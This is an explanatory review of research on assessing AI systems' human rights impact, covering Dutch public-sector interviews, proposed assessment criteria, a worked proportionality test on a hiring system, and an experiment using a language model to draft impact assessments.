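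ECNL has a weaker reply to the objection that the work is too much for small bodies. The blueprint says that its process needs significant investment and that careful human review may cancel out the time AI saves, but that rights come first when they conflict with efficiency. A national ministry could probably afford this. A small town may have nobody with human rights expertise, and would have to give up the tool or do a superficial assessment. The 2021 HUDERIA paper offered a more practical approach, matching scrutiny to risk and weighing the burden of repeated assessments against their benefit. The blueprint has no lighter procedure for small institutions.

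## Research on how to assess the human rights impact of AI

ECNL asked lawmakers to make human rights assessments compulsory at a time when, by its own account, few robust methods existed. At the University of Amsterdam, Skoric addresses this gap by studying how organisations should assess AI systems and whether their staff can do so.

According to her OECD profile, her doctoral topic at the university's Civic AI Lab was "inclusive normative design for AI systems", which includes methods for involving people in decisions about AI. It is unclear whether she has finished the doctorate. Her latest known papers from the university appeared in 2024, and she wrote them with colleagues, mainly Giovanni Sileno and Sennay Ghebreab of the same institute.

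### Interviews in Dutch public bodies

*Human rights in AI impact assessment*, by Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab, reports on interviews with 15 people who develop or assess AI in Dutch public institutions. The paper is undated but appears to be from 2023. Eleven interviews were about individual AI projects, and the other four were part of two case studies, one of national institutions and one of a large city. The interviews usually took an hour and followed a list of 30 questions about the project, how the team developed the system, and what could go wrong.

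Most of the 11 projects had no official or clear process for assessing impact. Almost all participants knew the general principles of responsible AI, but most said there was little help in applying them. Five said policymakers found it hard to assess AI models, partly because there were too many guidelines and no indication of which to use. It was often unclear who could decide to go ahead with a system, or on what legal basis.

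The city had clearer rules about who was responsible for what. But its risk questionnaire covered only systems on a fixed list, those that affected official decisions or services. Its internal guidance dealt with ethics, data protection and security but did not mention human rights as a whole. Staff were supposed to take politically sensitive systems to the responsible politicians but did not always do so.

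The national institutions were trying out IAMA, a Dutch questionnaire for assessing how algorithms affect human rights, used mainly by public bodies. A team using IAMA discusses why it wants an algorithm, how it will design it and how staff will use the output, and also answers separate questions on human rights. The teams found it a good way to start a discussion. But legal and privacy officers joined late, filling in the answers took much longer than planned, and data scientists thought terms such as "bias" were too vague to measure.

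They had particular difficulty assessing proportionality. They found no straightforward answer to whether AI was the best option given its effects on people's rights, and they struggled to decide when to prefer a slightly less effective but less intrusive alternative. It was also unclear who in the team should make these judgements.

The study is small, and its evidence on IAMA seems to come from just two interviews, both with data scientists, who are more likely than lawyers to want a metric for everything. Only one interviewee was a legal officer, and the researchers did not interview the people public bodies use these systems on. The study is good evidence that the problems occur, but much weaker evidence of how common they were across the Dutch government, where about 20 institutions were due to apply IAMA in 2023.

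### The case for human rights and against closed lists

Skoric and colleagues want assessments to start from human rights rather than general ethical principles. Two people can disagree about what is fair and have no way to settle it. Human rights are set out in treaties that bind almost every country, and courts have spent decades ruling on how to weigh one interest against another. The researchers think this leaves less room for what they call the "my ethics against yours" argument.

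Human rights are a convincing way to decide which interests count, because a team that has to go through a list of rights is less likely to forget freedom of assembly. They are a less convincing way to weigh those interests. Courts decide a particular case after hearing both sides, whereas a project team has to decide before anyone has used the system. The Dutch teams got stuck even though their questionnaire included human rights. The researchers concede that human rights law is incomplete and not fully adapted to AI.

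They also object to laws that fix in advance which systems are high-risk, as the draft EU AI Act and a Brazilian bill did, because the risk depends on how and where people use a system. For example, a city might plan its street repairs with software that counts residents' complaints. A legislator would probably not list that software as high-risk, but the city could neglect districts where few people know how to complain. On the other hand, lists are predictable and take little effort to apply, and without one every organisation has to check every system at least briefly. The draft of HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's assessment method, used a short first review for this check and required a full assessment only where there were clear signs of risk. That seems a sensible compromise, although the researchers criticised the draft for its lack of outside oversight.

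The researchers object to self-assessment because an organisation that has already paid for a system has an incentive to find its risks acceptable. Under the European Commission's 2021 proposal, providers would have checked their own high-risk products without clear external oversight or any duty to consult other people. The researchers want outside assessors, an oversight body or both, and suggest subsidies or help from civil society and research institutes to keep this affordable.

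Outside involvement is one of ten criteria at the end of the paper. Others include starting the assessment at the design stage and repeating it throughout the system's life, focusing first on harm to marginalised groups, making consultation mandatory and publishing the findings.

The team later turned its criteria into a checklist for judging assessment methods. *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI*, a paper by Skoric, Ghebreab and Sileno for a June 2024 conference in Singapore, lists 25 questions under five headings: normative framework, process, methodology, engagement and oversight. The questions include whether the organisation can stop a project if the harm is too great, whether a particular person has to approve the final assessment, and whether the assessors must weigh harm against benefit separately for each right.

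The questions draw on research into privacy, environmental, health and business assessments, but also on Skoric's own advocacy. Skoric and colleagues cite only one source for the recommendation to give guidance on how to consult outsiders, the 2021 HUDERIA paper that she co-wrote for ECNL. They left testing the criteria on real cases to future work, so nobody yet knows whether assessments that meet them prevent more harm.

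*Critical Criteria for AI Impact Assessment* (2024), a journal article with the same five headings, applies them to assessment processes from the standards bodies ISO, NIST and IEEE. The comparison is already becoming dated, because ISO/IEC 42005, the international standard on AI impact assessment, was still in preparation when the Singapore paper came out. BSI, the British standards body, announced the standard's publication a year later in *Framework published to assess ethical and operational impact of AI* (2025).

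### A hiring system under the three-part test

To help teams with proportionality, Skoric and colleagues adapt the three-part test of human rights law, which General Comment 37 applies to restrictions on peaceful assemblies. Their version has these parts:

- **Legality:** is the intended purpose of the system allowed and legal?
- **Internal legitimacy:** is the system effective in achieving that purpose?
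- **External legitimacy:** is the system necessary and proportionate, considering its impact on human rights?

One example is a technology company that wants AI to scan job applications and predict who would suit a post. The answers and figures here are invented to show how the test works.

The company first has to define its purpose. "Better hiring" is too vague, but "choose 200 of 1,000 applications for recruiters to read" is specific enough. It must explain why it needs AI for this rather than a shorter application form or another recruiter. It also checks that employment, equality and data protection law allow the system, and gives rejected applicants a way to challenge the result. Suppose the company does all this and passes the legality test.

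To assess internal legitimacy, the company tries the system on 1,000 old applications that experienced recruiters have carefully reread, judging 100 of the applicants qualified. The system's 200 choices include 80 of them, while the recruiters' original quick sort had found 75. The company also has to consider the cost of maintaining the system and whether applicants could trick it by copying phrases from the job advertisement. The company decides that the system is a little better than the old method.

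The third part is about the 20 qualified people the system missed. Of the 100 qualified applicants, 30 had taken a career break, mostly women who had looked after children. The system rejected 12 of these 30 (40%), but only 8 of the other 70 (about 11%). This suggests discrimination, so the company looks for a less harmful alternative and retrains the system without employment dates. The new version finds 77 qualified applicants and rejects people with and without career breaks at about the same rate. The original version fails the necessity test because the company can get nearly the same benefit with much less harm.

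That decision was easy because the company lost only three good candidates. It would have been much harder if the new version had found just 60. The researchers offer two principles for such cases: graver harm needs a greater benefit to outweigh it, and some infringements are unlawful whatever the benefit. They do not explain how to measure a benefit to the company against a harm to applicants.

This is a serious weakness because the Dutch teams using IAMA had got stuck on almost the same question as one in the proposed test: what trade-offs are possible if an alternative is slightly less effective but less harmful?

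The proposal does help a team reject an illegal or useless system before starting the more difficult analysis of rights. If the organisation also follows the wider criteria, the team will include a range of expertise from the start, and someone will be clearly responsible for the decision. That person may still not know what to decide. Interview participants asked for more examples, and a collection of real decisions with reasons would probably be more useful to them than another list of questions.

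### Mantelero's model and PaFRIA

Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, proposes a different order. Assessors first estimate the likelihood and severity of harm to each right separately, without combining the results into an overall score, and only then balance competing interests. In the hiring example, the company could not offset a high risk of discrimination with a low risk to privacy. It would still have to make a judgement at the end, but it would already know which right was in danger and how badly.

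Mantelero also criticizes IAMA for not adequately assessing the rights at stake and for concentrating on the user's needs and the product's features, according to a summary by Skoric and two colleagues. Skoric and colleagues called a 2021 version of Mantelero's own approach, which he developed with Samantha Esposito, sound and complete, but thought it was probably too burdensome for small systems. It required extensive research, fieldwork and consultation, and nobody had yet tested it in practice.

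PaFRIA is built around participation, whereas Mantelero's model relies on structured risk analysis. In *Proposing PaFRIA*, Ullstein, Hohendanner and colleagues (2026) designed it for deployers who must carry out an assessment under Article 27 of the AI Act. They revised the process repeatedly with deployers, affected users and experts, and turned six groups of tensions that came up into design principles. In the hiring example, the company discovered the problem only because someone thought to compare applicants with and without career breaks. If the company had used a participatory process, a parent returning to work might have raised the problem at the first meeting.

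Companies might not consult the people their AI affects unless they have to. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 AI practitioners, interviewed ten of them, and found that companies involve stakeholders mainly for commercial reasons, such as value to customers or compliance with rules. Customer value may give a maker of hiring software little reason to consult rejected job applicants, who are not its customers. Most of the respondents came from an online research panel, so the survey is a poor guide to exact rates, but the general finding supports Skoric's view that consultation should be mandatory.

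### Drafting an assessment with a language model

Consultation and outside experts cost money, which is a problem for the small organisations that ECNL's blueprint did little to help. *Automating Fundamental Right Impact Assessment* (Zhang, Skoric and Sileno, 2024) presents AFRIA, an experimental method meant to make the early stages of a fundamental rights impact assessment cheaper by using a language model to draft parts of it. AFRIA is based on AHA!, a 2023 project by researchers at Microsoft, Harvard and elsewhere. Unlike AHA!, AFRIA has publicly available code.

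A system that screens job applications is one of AFRIA's five test cases. The user describes the system, lists the groups it may affect and names the kinds of mistake to consider, such as rejecting a suitable applicant. The model then writes its own list of stakeholders and fills in a table with a row for each group and a column for each kind of mistake. The table for the hiring example has 132 cells, covering 11 groups and 12 kinds of mistake.

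For each cell, the model writes a short scenario and then summarises the harm. In one scenario, the system wrongly rejects a qualified applicant, who loses the chance to impress the hiring team. The user can also ask which rights the harm affects, how to reduce it, and how severe and likely it is. For this applicant, the model listed the affected rights as the rights to work, to non-discrimination, and to education and training. As an illustration not taken from AFRIA's output, a sensible mitigation would be for a recruiter to reread a sample of the rejected applications.

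The sample output in the team's conference slides is uneven. The model was supposed to suggest stakeholders the user had missed, but its list for the hiring system has the same 11 groups the user entered, sorted into direct and indirect stakeholders. For an applicant whom the system wrongly put through to an interview, the model listed the right to education without explaining the connection.

Zhang and colleagues ran AFRIA with GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, and produced 2,189 cells describing harms. They counted a harm as meaningful if it followed plausibly from the mistake, did real damage and affected the specified group. About 9% of the cells came from scenarios that made no sense, and the researchers excluded these. Of the rest, 93.7% contained meaningful harms. If the excluded cells are counted as failures, the figure is about 85%. AHA!, which combined an older model with answers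 from crowd workers, had scored 93%.

The model did much worse on rights. The researchers checked 168 cells, again left out those with bad scenarios, and found meaningful rights impacts in about 89 of the remaining 153 (58.2%). The model sometimes described one right but named another, for example calling the right to health the right to life. The researchers counted this as an error because an organisation without a lawyer might not notice it.

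They looked only briefly at the other output. The suggested mitigation measures mostly made sense, but the model rated severity and likelihood as high in almost every case, always with very high confidence. Such ratings are useless for an approach like Mantelero's, in which assessors have to tell serious risks from minor ones.

Even the good result on harms calls for caution, because the researchers graded their own tool's output and measured whether the listed harms made sense, not how many were missing. Missing harms matter more in an impact assessment, because staff can quickly delete a silly suggestion but may not notice a gap until someone gets hurt. AFRIA also works from a description of a system, without test data. It could have prompted the company in the hiring example to check for discrimination against women, but it could not have revealed the 40% rejection rate.

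Zhang and colleagues write that using AI to assess the impact of AI sounds ironic, if not misplaced, because the model may repeat the biases it is supposed to find. In their slides, they ask whether using AI this way could "remove the human component where it is more needed". They see AFRIA mainly as a tool for early screening, when only developers and product owners are involved and a long list of possible harms might lead them to reconsider. Mantelero also warns against automating these assessments.

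The percentages are now mostly of historical interest. GPT-3.5-turbo was not the best model available even in 2024, and current models are far more capable and would probably make fewer mistakes in identifying rights. Even with a better model, someone still has to consult the people affected, and the model cannot take legal responsibility for the decision.

Pandit and Rintamäki (2025), in *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR’s DPIA*, propose a more modest kind of automation, in which software helps organisations reuse their data protection impact assessments, as the amended AI Act allows. This should be safer than asking a model to invent scenarios, since staff have already reviewed the material, but it could still lead them to neglect rights other than privacy.

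By 2026 practitioners were using general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude in human rights assessments to plan the work, scan records and analyse data. Rowena Rodrigues of Trilateral Research, a research consultancy, expects this to become standard practice. In *No Walkovers*, an article written for the British Institute of International and Comparative Law after a roundtable in June 2026, she argues that people should define the scope, take part in every stage and have the power to overrule the tool, not just review its output at the end. She particularly warns against letting AI decide whose concerns matter most, or treating its summaries as a full account of what affected people think.

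Rodrigues's article contains no new tests, so it does not show how well current models do this work. Its most useful advice is that assessors should record which tool and version they used, which impacts it identified, who checked them, and whether that person agreed. Periodic reviews would then measure how often people overruled the tool and how often it was wrong, which would give organisations the kind of evidence that the AFRIA experiment could not provide.
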